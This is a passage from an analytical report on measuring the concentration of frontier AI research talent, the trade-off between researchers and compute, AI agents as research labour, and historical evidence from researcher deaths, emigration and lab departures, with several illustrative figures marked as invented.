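For a start-up with 30 names on one list, 40 on the other and four on both, this gives an estimate of 253. One more match would lower it to 211, and one fewer would raise it to 317. If a lab names nobody in its model reports and there is no other second list, the range has to come from its total staff and a guess at the share who are researchers. The range should be especially wide if You et al. rate the staff total as uncertain.

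### From a range of counts to a range for the index

The table applies this to four labs. Lab A is the one from the earlier example, and lab D is a Chinese lab with few public profiles. The narrow definition covers only research scientists, and the broad one adds engineers who train and improve models.

| Low and high counts (all figures invented) | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
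| Lab A | 1,800–2,400 | 400–550 |
| Lab B | 1,000–1,400 | 450–600 |
| Lab C | 600–800 | 200–250 |
| Lab D | 400–1,000 | 150–400 |
| HHI | 0.27–0.38 | 0.26–0.32 |
| Effective number of employers | 2.7–3.7 | 3.1–3.8 |

To find the error range, the analyst has to calculate the HHI for every combination of low and high counts, 16 for each definition, which is easy in a spreadsheet. Using only all the low counts and then all the high ones gives too narrow a range, 0.30 to 0.33 under the broad definition, because errors in the same direction partly cancel out when the counts become shares. Here the broad HHI is highest when A has its high count and the others have their low ones, and lowest in the opposite case. These are extreme cases rather than a 95% interval, since all four errors are unlikely to occur in this combination.

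In every combination, A and B together employ at least 57% of the researchers. A is the largest lab in every broad count, but B may be ahead in the narrow ones. A alone employs more than half of all researchers in only some of the broad combinations, so the analyst shouldn't claim that it does.

A year-to-year change of 0.01 in the HHI would be tiny compared with these ranges. It could still be real if the same errors affected both years, so a study of trends should calculate an error range for the change itself.

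### Faults that recur

Chinese labs often look too small in profile data. China blocks LinkedIn, and the local version closed in 2023. ETO's *Documentation* for the AI company dataset it built with CSET advises "extreme caution" with workforce figures for companies outside the United States. To check coverage, an analyst can search for the profiles of people named in each lab's model reports. If 75% of an American lab's contributors have profiles but 15% of a Chinese lab's do, profile counts will understate the Chinese lab's size relative to the American lab's by a factor of five.

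A reorganisation can look like hiring at one unit and departures at another. Nolan cites a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors within a year, with some staff moving to Isomorphic Labs, another Alphabet company. Some of the 13 authors whom Zeki counted as having left DeepMind may therefore still work for Alphabet. If the apparent hiring disappears when the analyst counts the whole parent company, it was probably a reorganisation. Another typical sign is that many people change employer on the same date.

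An analyst can also count a person with two affiliations twice, once at each lab. This has happened if the labs' totals add up to more than the number of distinct people.

Researchers on paid leave before joining a rival, such as those bound by DeepMind's non-compete clauses, are harder to assign to a lab. Google says it uses these clauses selectively, according to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*. During the leave, a researcher may be on the old lab's payroll and on a press list of the new lab's recruits, while working for neither. An announced move with no start date can indicate such leave. It is best to list these people separately and check whether assigning them to either lab changes the result.

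Commercial data can also change without explanation. Zeki Data's press release *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) calls the company's proprietary data the most accurate of their kind ever created. Zeki's 2024 report covered 140,000 top AI scientists and engineers, according to HRTech Cube, while its 2025 report covered 800,000 AI professionals, according to *The state of AI talent in 2025* (Spanz, 2025). The field can't have grown nearly sixfold in a year, so Zeki must have changed its coverage or definition, and comparing the two reports won't show a trend. Changes in a supplier's data can also make every lab's count jump or stop changing at the same time. ETO's workforce figures stopped updating in late 2024 because of changes in its supplier's data, and ETO archived the whole dataset in May 2026.

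### Privacy and security

A matched list of researchers is more sensitive than the sources behind it. A paper shows a name and an employer, but the combined record may also include the person's specialism, nationality, job history and likely pay. Like a contributor list, it could help rivals recruit. An intelligence service could also use it to find someone who knows how a model works and has relatives in the service's country. Much of the information is already public, so a determined government could build its own list, but a ready-made one would save it a lot of work.

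There is already a market for this information. The Mainstream's *Frontier AI Moneyball reveals a new generation of talent* describes a free report from Zeki on the 2,000 people Zeki considers the most innovative in frontier AI. The report covers where the best of them work and where to find new talent, including people recruiters have overlooked.

Measuring concentration requires far less detail. An analyst can leave out nationality and pay, replace names with random codes, store the key separately and delete it when the checks are finished. Scrambling names with a standard formula protects people less, because anyone with a list of likely names can run the same formula and compare the results. Published tables should merge small groups, because even totals can identify people. For example, a rival could use a table showing that a lab's only two specialists in some technique work in Zurich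 to find them. In Britain and the EU, data-protection law can apply even to information from public pages.

But strict anonymity rules can make it hard to judge whether the matching was accurate, as they did in *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*. *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) proposes a way to estimate a total from two lists without deciding which records belong to the same person. This could avoid the need for a permanent matched file, but the analyst would still have to obtain and protect both lists.

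### A checklist for published figures

- Which jobs count as research, and does the conclusion hold under another reasonable definition?
- Which employers are in the total, and does the count cover whole companies or only their AI divisions?
- Do all the counts refer to the same date?
- How did the analyst estimate the people missing from the data, and could the same people be missing from every source?
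- What share of each lab's known researchers appears in the data, especially at Chinese labs?
- Could a reorganisation, double counting or a change in a supplier's data explain the result?
- Is there a range, and is the headline still true at both ends of it?
- Has the publisher explained the method well enough for someone else to check it without publishing anyone's name?

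## Whether researchers or computing power explain who leads

Even a careful estimate of concentration can't show whether more researchers help a lab build better models. A lab also needs computing power to test its researchers' ideas, and money pays for both. Economists study such problems with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. For AI research, the inputs are researchers, research compute (the computing power a lab uses for experiments and training rather than to serve customers) and existing knowledge.

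### A formula for research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate at which a lab improves its algorithms as:

rate of improvement = θ × A<sup>φ</sup> × F<sup>λ</sup>

A is the quality of the lab's existing algorithms. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. F is research effort. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the progress, because teams working in parallel repeat some of one another's work. θ is a constant that sets the scale.

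Research effort combines compute (K) and labour (L):

F = [γK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of compute, a lab will use about 20% more compute per researcher if σ is 2, but only about 5% more if σ is 0.5, because extra chips are then a poor replacement for people.

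Either case is plausible. A larger staff can design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, which saves compute. But at some point an idea needs a large-scale test, which more thinking can't replace.

In two hypothetical cases, γ is 0.5 and a lab's compute, labour and research effort all start at 1. The lab then hires more researchers but buys no more chips.

| Researchers (all figures invented) | Research effort if substitution is easy (σ = 2) | Research effort if substitution is hard (σ = 0.5) |
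|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 1.46 | 1.33 |
| Ten times as many | 4.33 | 1.82 |
| 100 times as many | 30.3 | 1.98 |

Doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 46% in the easy case and 33% in the hard one, so it would be hard to tell from ordinary hiring which case a lab is in. The difference becomes very large only when the number of researchers grows many times over. With a σ of 0.5, research effort can never reach twice its starting level, however many people the lab hires, because they would all have to share the same chips.

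The elasticity can also determine which of two labs leads. Suppose lab P has 4,000 researchers and 100,000 chips, lab Q has 2,000 researchers and 200,000 chips, and 1,000 researchers or 100,000 chips count as one unit. If researchers and chips substitute easily for each other, P's research effort is 2.25 and Q's is 2. If substitution is hard, P's effort falls to 1.6 and Q's stays at 2. P employs two-thirds of the researchers in both cases but leads only when substitution is easy.

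### Two opposite answers from four labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each lab picks the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. Under that assumption, σ is how strongly compute per employee responds to the price of labour relative to compute. The regression has 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, but the date ranges listed for the four labs add up to only 25 years.

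Their baseline model gives a σ of 2.58, which means that compute per employee rises about sixfold when pay doubles relative to the price of compute. The two inputs are therefore easy to substitute for each other.

Their other model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. If a lab's compute grows tenfold, and so does the compute needed to train its largest model, the lab can run no more of these experiments than before. With this measure, the estimated σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

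| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four labs | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| All four labs, from 2020 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All four labs, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, the threshold under which inputs mostly complement each other rather than replace each other. The baseline result therefore depends on how the analyst prices a chip.

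The data can't show which model is right. Nobody outside the labs had yearly figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every lab and year. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments rather than final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, but a fixed ratio of one-third looks doubtful even for OpenAI.

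The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the experiments model. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The regression also controls for training compute, which holds research compute constant too. It can then detect only whether staff numbers fall when labour becomes relatively expensive, and at four fast-growing labs they hardly fell.

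Better records for the same labs might not settle the question. Chips became cheaper for all four at about the same time, while pay, staff numbers and training runs grew. With so few labs, the 27 observations are closer to one shared trend than to 27 separate tests. The headcounts also include operations and product staff. The model treats every employee as equally skilled, so it can't be used to test whether a small group of exceptional people matters more than a large staff.

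### Later estimates from one lab

Several 2026 analyses assume an elasticity instead of estimating one. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. This is the middle case, with a σ of 1. In this model, doubling the number of researchers raises progress by 46%, and doubling research compute raises it by 37%.

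METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prompted that analysis. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

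Tadepalli argues for a share below 50%. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to buy more research compute for them, and that compute would account for part of the acceleration. Whitfill and Wu faced the same difficulty, since a lab that gains labour also tends to gain compute.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour the doubling would require. Better algorithms are only one source of better models, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour would have to grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the guess to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. The result is sensitive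 to the weight on labour. Using Tadepalli's 0.55 instead of Cotra's 0.5 lowers the range from four to nine times to about 3.5 to 7.4 times. If labour were as hard to substitute for compute as in the invented case, no amount of extra labour would double progress.

### Algorithms and the compute behind them

The most direct evidence from a lab's management is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic published on 4 December. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, but that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

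The two statements are compatible because they concern different uses of compute. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, many far fewer, so enormous training runs can't explain their gains. But Anthropic also needs compute to run experiments, produce artificial training data and train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A lab could therefore need huge amounts of compute to discover an algorithm that lets the final training run use very little.

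Kaplan's figures show how much capability can improve after a model's initial training on text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The rise may be due to better ideas for the later stages, or Anthropic may have used more compute on them. Kaplan has data that outsiders lack, but Anthropic is campaigning for regulators to rely less on the size of training runs, so it has a reason to stress how small its own have been.

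Outside estimates agree that efficiency has improved quickly but disagree about the rate. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text fell about threefold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7, for a combined reduction of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

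Their largest models used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's 10<sup>26</sup>, and some designs help only at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. When innovations work this way, a lab that buys more chips will appear to have better algorithms even if its researchers have discovered nothing new. Davidson thinks the distortion is small if labs measure their progress every few months, as they probably do, because compute grows little in that time.

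Epoch AI considers "algorithmic progress" a misnomer because the term also covers better data. If data account for most of the gains, the engineers who collect and filter text may contribute as much as the people who design models, which affects whom to count as research talent.

### Compute at the leading labs

Epoch AI estimates the total compute that five labs used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

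| Lab | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The HHI of the median estimates is 0.22, equivalent to 4.5 equal labs, so compute was spread fairly evenly among these five. The labs' ranking by compute doesn't match their ranking by capability very well. On Anthropic's index in November 2026, Anthropic's best released model scored 179.4 and OpenAI's scored 176.4, although Anthropic had started the year with only 68% as much compute as OpenAI. (Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones, so the three-point lead may not be real.) Chip ownership matches capability even less well. *Frontier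 labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI judged in May that DeepMind was behind both OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents.

Anthropic's compute gap with OpenAI may be closing and may not extend to research, so we can't conclude that its researchers made up for a lack of chips. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. If capacity grew at the same rates, Anthropic would go from 68% to 91% of OpenAI's compute within a year. The capacity estimates also include chips that serve customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025. If Anthropic used three-quarters of its own (an invented share), it would have had slightly more research compute than OpenAI.

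Neither the efficiency estimates nor the compute data show that more researchers mean more progress. Efficiency is a result of research, and the same gain could come from a larger staff, more experiments, help from AI or an idea in a rival's paper. The compute data leave out staff, and adding staff counts doesn't help much because compute per employee is nearly the same at Anthropic (about 380 H100-equivalents) and OpenAI (about 390), based on Epoch AI's estimates and the nearest available staff counts. When labs with more people also have more chips, comparing them can't separate the two effects. Success also brings in money to hire people and buy chips, so causation may run the other way.

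Existing knowledge also complicates the comparison, because a lab that can copy the leaders should need fewer researchers and experiments to reach the same point. It should then use a larger share of its research and development compute for final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of two Chinese developers and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. OpenAI is the only other case, so the evidence is inconclusive.

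A better test would change one input while the other stayed the same. OpenAI came close to this in August 2026, when it restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons. The chips assigned to certain experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The episode shows how quickly a lab can redirect research compute, but it gives no estimate of σ because OpenAI didn't publish how the change affected progress.

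### When AI agents do the research

AI agents make "labour" in the formula harder to measure. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. Before June, the ratio had been below one. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

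In October, Epoch AI found that this use, measured at the same prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That rate can't last long, because after a year the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million a day. The dollar figures also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model. Willison (2026) guesses that a steep jump in late July came when OpenAI's staff gained access to the model the company later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending can therefore double without labour doubling, and more labour doesn't guarantee proportionally more progress.

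Whitfill and Wu's formula has a place for agents:

L = human researchers + (A × inference compute / compute cost of one AI researcher)

The term in brackets is the number of AI researchers a lab can run, assuming that each can do everything a human researcher can. Inference compute is the computing power used to run finished models. Better algorithms (a higher A) let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows even if the lab hires nobody. The lab also no longer buys labour and compute separately, because it can use a chip either to run an AI researcher or to run the experiment it designed.

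We can only guess how much an agent's work should count, and the guess can change which lab looks larger. Suppose lab R has 1,000 researchers and three agent-workdays for each human workday, while lab S has 500 researchers and nine agent-workdays for each human workday. Lab S looks larger only if an agent-workday counts for more than a third of a human workday.

| How to count agents (all figures invented) | Lab R | Lab S | R's share |
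|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |
| One agent-workday as a tenth of a human one | 1,300 | 950 | 58% |
| One agent-workday as a full human one | 4,000 | 5,000 | 44% |

Counting agents as separate employees may also overstate what they can do together. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell argues that models of AI progress wrongly assume that a lab can divide research among any number of virtual researchers. Someone still has to split the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

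Evidence from code has similar limits. Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex project would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced work judged to need more than 24 hours without AI on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

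### Whether headcount still matters

One view is that headcount is becoming a poorer measure of a lab's research capacity. If agents supply most of the labour, that capacity depends mainly on how many agents the lab can run and how good they are. A lab with few people and many chips could then outdo a lab with the opposite mix, and the concentration of research labour would resemble the concentration of compute. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved its recent speed-up by hiring any number of people. Agents are also acquiring some of the practical skill that made experienced engineers hard to replace. OpenAI reports that agents excel at fixing faults in its research systems, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers.

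The opposing view is that the work agents can't do becomes more valuable as they speed up everything else. In a hypothetical project, people spend 80 days writing code and running experiments, and 20 days choosing ideas and judging results. If agents make the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days instead of 100, and judgement takes up 71% of the time instead of 20%. A colleague who could halve the time spent on judgement would make the original project 11% faster and the new one 56% faster, so a lab that uses agents should be willing to pay much more for such a person.

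Current evidence fits this second view fairly well. At OpenAI, very little of what agents write is high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that models tested on open-ended tasks from Epoch's own work handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. The falling share of juniors among Anthropic's technical staff also fits, although a company might hire fewer juniors for other reasons.

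But that evidence describes current models, and the human share of the work may keep shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both making AI researchers cheaper to run and reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do. If that share shrinks only a little, more agents will mostly add to the work waiting for the same few people, but if it shrinks a lot, those people will become less important too. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as a possible bottleneck alongside human labour. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so human judgement could be especially scarce for only a short time.

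Total headcount is probably becoming a worse measure. The number of people who choose research directions matters more, but that group is small and hard to identify from outside. An analyst can at least report human researchers, agent use and research compute separately instead of combining them with an arbitrary weight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how much AI research AI itself performs and how labs divide their compute. If several labs published both figures every year, economists could estimate σ without assuming that every lab spends a third as much on research compute as on training.

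## What happened when researchers moved in large numbers

The labs with the best models find it easiest to recruit, so talent and capability would be correlated even if an extra researcher made no difference. In a hypothetical example, lab A leads in year one only because it has more chips. Its lead attracts 100 of lab B's best researchers in year two. Someone comparing the labs in year three would find both the stronger staff and the better models at A, even though A's lead still comes entirely from its chips.

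A better test uses moves unrelated to the employer's prospects, such as those that followed a death or a change of government. It also needs a comparison group, because AI models improve every year. If a lab loses a fifth of its researchers and its test score then rises by 10 points, while similar labs' scores rise by 14, the loss probably reduced its gain by about 4 points (these numbers are also invented). The test must also allow time for the effect to appear, since a model released in December may be based mostly on work done that spring.

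No known move between frontier labs meets all these conditions. Economists have found events in the history of science that come closer.

### When star scientists die

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They matched the dead scientists' co-authors with similar researchers whose star collaborators were still alive. After the death, the co-authors' output was about 8% lower than the comparison group's, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited. Leaving out papers written with the star made the difference smaller but did not remove it.

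The effect became statistically clear only three to four years after the death, and the co-authors never recovered. Those who worked on topics most similar to the star's lost 12%. Co-authors at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere, so working on similar problems seems to have mattered more than working in the same place. Co-authors of heavily cited stars lost more, but co-authors of heavily funded stars did not, which suggests that losing the star's ideas mattered more than losing the funding.

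A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), looked at whole fields of research instead of individual co-authors, using the fields of 452 stars who died while still active. After a star's death, the number of papers by collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. Within five years, this increase had fully made up for the collaborators' decline. The extra work was also unusually good, as the non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%.

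A star can therefore help close collaborators while discouraging other researchers from entering the field. Someone who measured only the collaborators' output would conclude that the star's death had damaged the field, even though the total number of papers, if anything, rose slightly.

### Dismissals and emigration

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used these dismissals to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed, with data from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that losing colleagues made them less productive, even when those colleagues had been very good.

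This study and the one that found an 8% fall among dead stars' co-authors measured different relationships, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Co-authors have worked together, while professors in the same department may never do so. Students depend on senior scientists more than other professors do, and Borjas and Doran (2012) note in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* that Waldinger had earlier found lasting harm to doctoral students whose departments lost their stars.

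Borjas and Doran studied an influx of talent in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (NBER, 2012). They report that more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the collapse, about 30% of them to the United States. Decades of isolation had left the two countries with different specialities. Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American one on integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. Almost nobody had expected the collapse, so Americans had not chosen their fields with it in mind. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans who suddenly had many new rivals with those who had few.

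Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research became less productive. They wrote fewer outstanding papers, and the weaker researchers among them became more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no sign that the émigrés had greatly increased total output. Their explanation is that the newcomers brought new ideas but also took some of the limited number of university posts and journal pages.

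### Inventors in large clusters

The best-known evidence that concentration itself makes people more productive comes from patents. Moretti's *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2019) begins with Rochester, New York, where Kodak employed more than half of all inventors in 1996. Digital photography destroyed the market for film, and by 2007 the city's community of inventors had shrunk by 49% relative to other cities. Inventors outside Kodak and the photography business also became less productive, and their patents fell by about 19% in relative terms.

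Moretti then estimated from data on inventors across the United States that doubling the number of inventors in the same field and city raises each one's patents by about 4.7%. By that estimate, halving Rochester's cluster should have reduced its other inventors' patents by only about 4%, not 19%. Something else probably reduced their patenting too, perhaps the wider decline of a city that had lost its main employer.

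A later comment on Moretti's paper casts doubt on the national estimate. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Wiebe (2026) found a mistake in each of the two tests meant to show that large clusters cause more patents. One test was supposed to follow inventors before and after they changed cities, but it didn't use the change in cluster size that came from moving. The other relied on growth in the number of inventors elsewhere, but the data were in the wrong order, so the code subtracted one city's figures from another's. With both mistakes corrected, neither test shows a clear effect.

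That doesn't prove clusters have no effect, because errors in recording who moved could hide one. But the remaining evidence is a correlation, which may exist because inventors prefer to live where the best employers are. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe adds that patents from larger clusters appear lower in quality when citation figures are calculated correctly.

### What carries over to labs that need compute

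University scientists in the 1930s needed less equipment than a frontier lab does. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, cite another study by Waldinger, which found that universities recovered from wartime bombing but not from the loss of their scientists. Their own study examined about 100 fires, floods and other disasters at modern research institutions, comparing the heads of the damaged laboratories with similar scientists elsewhere. These disasters, however, cut publications by 16% on average, with no sign of recovery even 20 years later.

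The type of equipment made the difference. Scientists who lost things they could buy again recovered within about two years, but those who lost things they had made themselves, such as genetic strains bred over many years, usually did not. (The exceptions were mostly in older laboratories, where scientists recovered by changing direction.)

A frontier lab's chips are more replaceable than its training code, filtered datasets and private tests, though replacing chips can take a long time. Researchers who leave have to give up the code, datasets and tests, which stay with the old lab. A recruit may therefore achieve less in the first year than at the old lab, and the old lab may lose less than the recruit's reputation suggests.

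A lab's chips are also like the limited university posts in the Soviet case, because recruits have to share them with the people already there. But a lab that loses a star may not benefit from newcomers as the biologists' fields did, because few outsiders have enough compute to take over the work. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to "big science", where one or a few large teams do most of the work, a description that fits frontier AI well.

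### Meta's recruits of 2025

Meta's Llama 4 models had a poor reception when they came out in April 2025, and the company responded with the recruitment drive that produced the nine-figure offers. One of Keenable's lists includes 24 researchers who moved to Meta from other frontier labs between January 2025 and August 2026. Most arrived in June and July 2025, including 13 in June. One of the 24, Shengjia Zhao, became chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence group a month after leaving OpenAI. The list leaves out recruits from Scale AI and other employers that Keenable doesn't class as frontier labs, so the drive was larger than the list shows.

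The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after the busiest month of hiring. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored it 52 on its general index, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. That score put Meta close behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The recruits very likely contributed, but there are reasons not to credit them with all 34 points. Meta hired them because Llama 4 had gone badly, and a company usually does better after an unusually bad result, whatever it changes. Every leading lab's models improved during those months, so part of the gain only kept Meta level with its rivals. Meta could also give the new group far more compute than most start-ups have.

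In October 2025 Meta also laid off more than 600 people from its AI division, as *AI Spillover is Different* notes. That is 25 times the number of recruits on Keenable's list. The layoffs may also have helped the next model if they removed layers of management or ended weaker projects.

Later scores are even harder to connect with the recruits of 2025, because by the second half of 2026 Meta had hired more researchers and lost some of those recruits, including the one with the billion-dollar package.

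### DeepSeek's home-trained authors

DeepSeek caught up with the leaders without hiring from them on a comparable scale. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, studied more than 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

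DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1 model solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1 and 39.2% for DeepSeek's V3, released less than a month before R1. R1 started from the same base model as V3, and most of the difference came from further training by reinforcement learning. A score can therefore double within weeks without many people moving. An analyst who saw such a jump just after a famous researcher arrived might easily credit the newcomer.

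DeepSeek shows that a lab doesn't need to recruit from American labs to come close to the frontier, but knowledge from those labs may still have mattered. American companies had published much of the underlying research, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Affiliations are also an imperfect guide to where people learned their skills. Someone who trained at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing could have learned a lot from an American company without leaving China.

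DeepSeek's success depended on its chips and funding as well as on where its staff had studied. It had a large stock of chips from before the tightest American export controls, and its parent, a hedge fund, could pay for research without outside investors. Hundreds of Chinese AI companies could recruit from the same universities as DeepSeek, but very few produced a model as good as R1.

### Departures from Thinking Machines and DeepMind

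Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 after leaving OpenAI. Within a year, the company lost several of its co-founders. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. That is a much bigger loss for a young company than three departures would be for Google.

The departures' effect on capability is almost impossible to measure. Before January, the company's main product was Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt open-weight models made by others. It had not released a frontier model of its own, so there is no earlier score to compare with a later one. A delay to its first model could be due to the departures, a shortage of compute, a change of plan or whatever disagreement made people leave.

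OpenAI's gain is no easier to measure. According to Keenable, Zoph and Metz left OpenAI again in August 2026, Zoph for Google DeepMind and Metz for Meta. They had been there for about seven months, less time than Meta's new group took to release its first model.

Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind was already behind in coding agents in May 2026, so the departures that summer can't have caused that gap. A comparison over time can easily get this order of events wrong. Nolan names nine prominent researchers who left in 2026. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead the work on Gemini, and John Jumper left in June, and two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed Jumper to Anthropic. In August Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. The gap may instead have caused some of the departures, since current and former staff told Nolan that frustration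 over Google's position in the AI race was one reason people were leaving.

Any decline in late 2026 could have causes other than the departures. Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind on the day the four founders of Discovery Loop left, so the change of leadership could also explain a decline. DeepMind was also still hiring more researchers than it lost. The absence of a decline by the end of the year would prove little, because models released in the autumn would still include work from Shazeer's time on Gemini.

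The choice of capability measure matters too. Jumper and the two researchers who followed him were best known for predicting protein structures. Their departure could set back DeepMind's biology research without affecting Gemini's coding score. A fair test would use a separate measure for each group that lost people, as the study of co-authors did when it separated those who worked on the star's topics from the rest.

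### Hiring AI workers from other companies

These cases involve a few famous people at a handful of labs, whereas *AI Spillover is Different* uses data on ordinary AI workers at 3,502 listed American companies to estimate how much a company gains from the expertise of its recruits' former employers. It averages the share of AI workers at each former employer, weighted by the number of recruits who came from there. If 60 recruits came from a company where 1% of staff worked on AI and 40 came from one where 5% did (invented numbers), the average would be 2.6%.

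Wang, Feng and Sun then relate this average to sales, after allowing for each company's materials, capital and staff. The estimated coefficient is about 0.005, which means that a company whose recruits came from employers with twice the share of AI workers would have sales about 0.35% higher. They consider this large because AI workers were only 0.2% of all staff. Earlier studies found an effect of 2–3% for ordinary information technology, but IT workers made up about 2% of staff.

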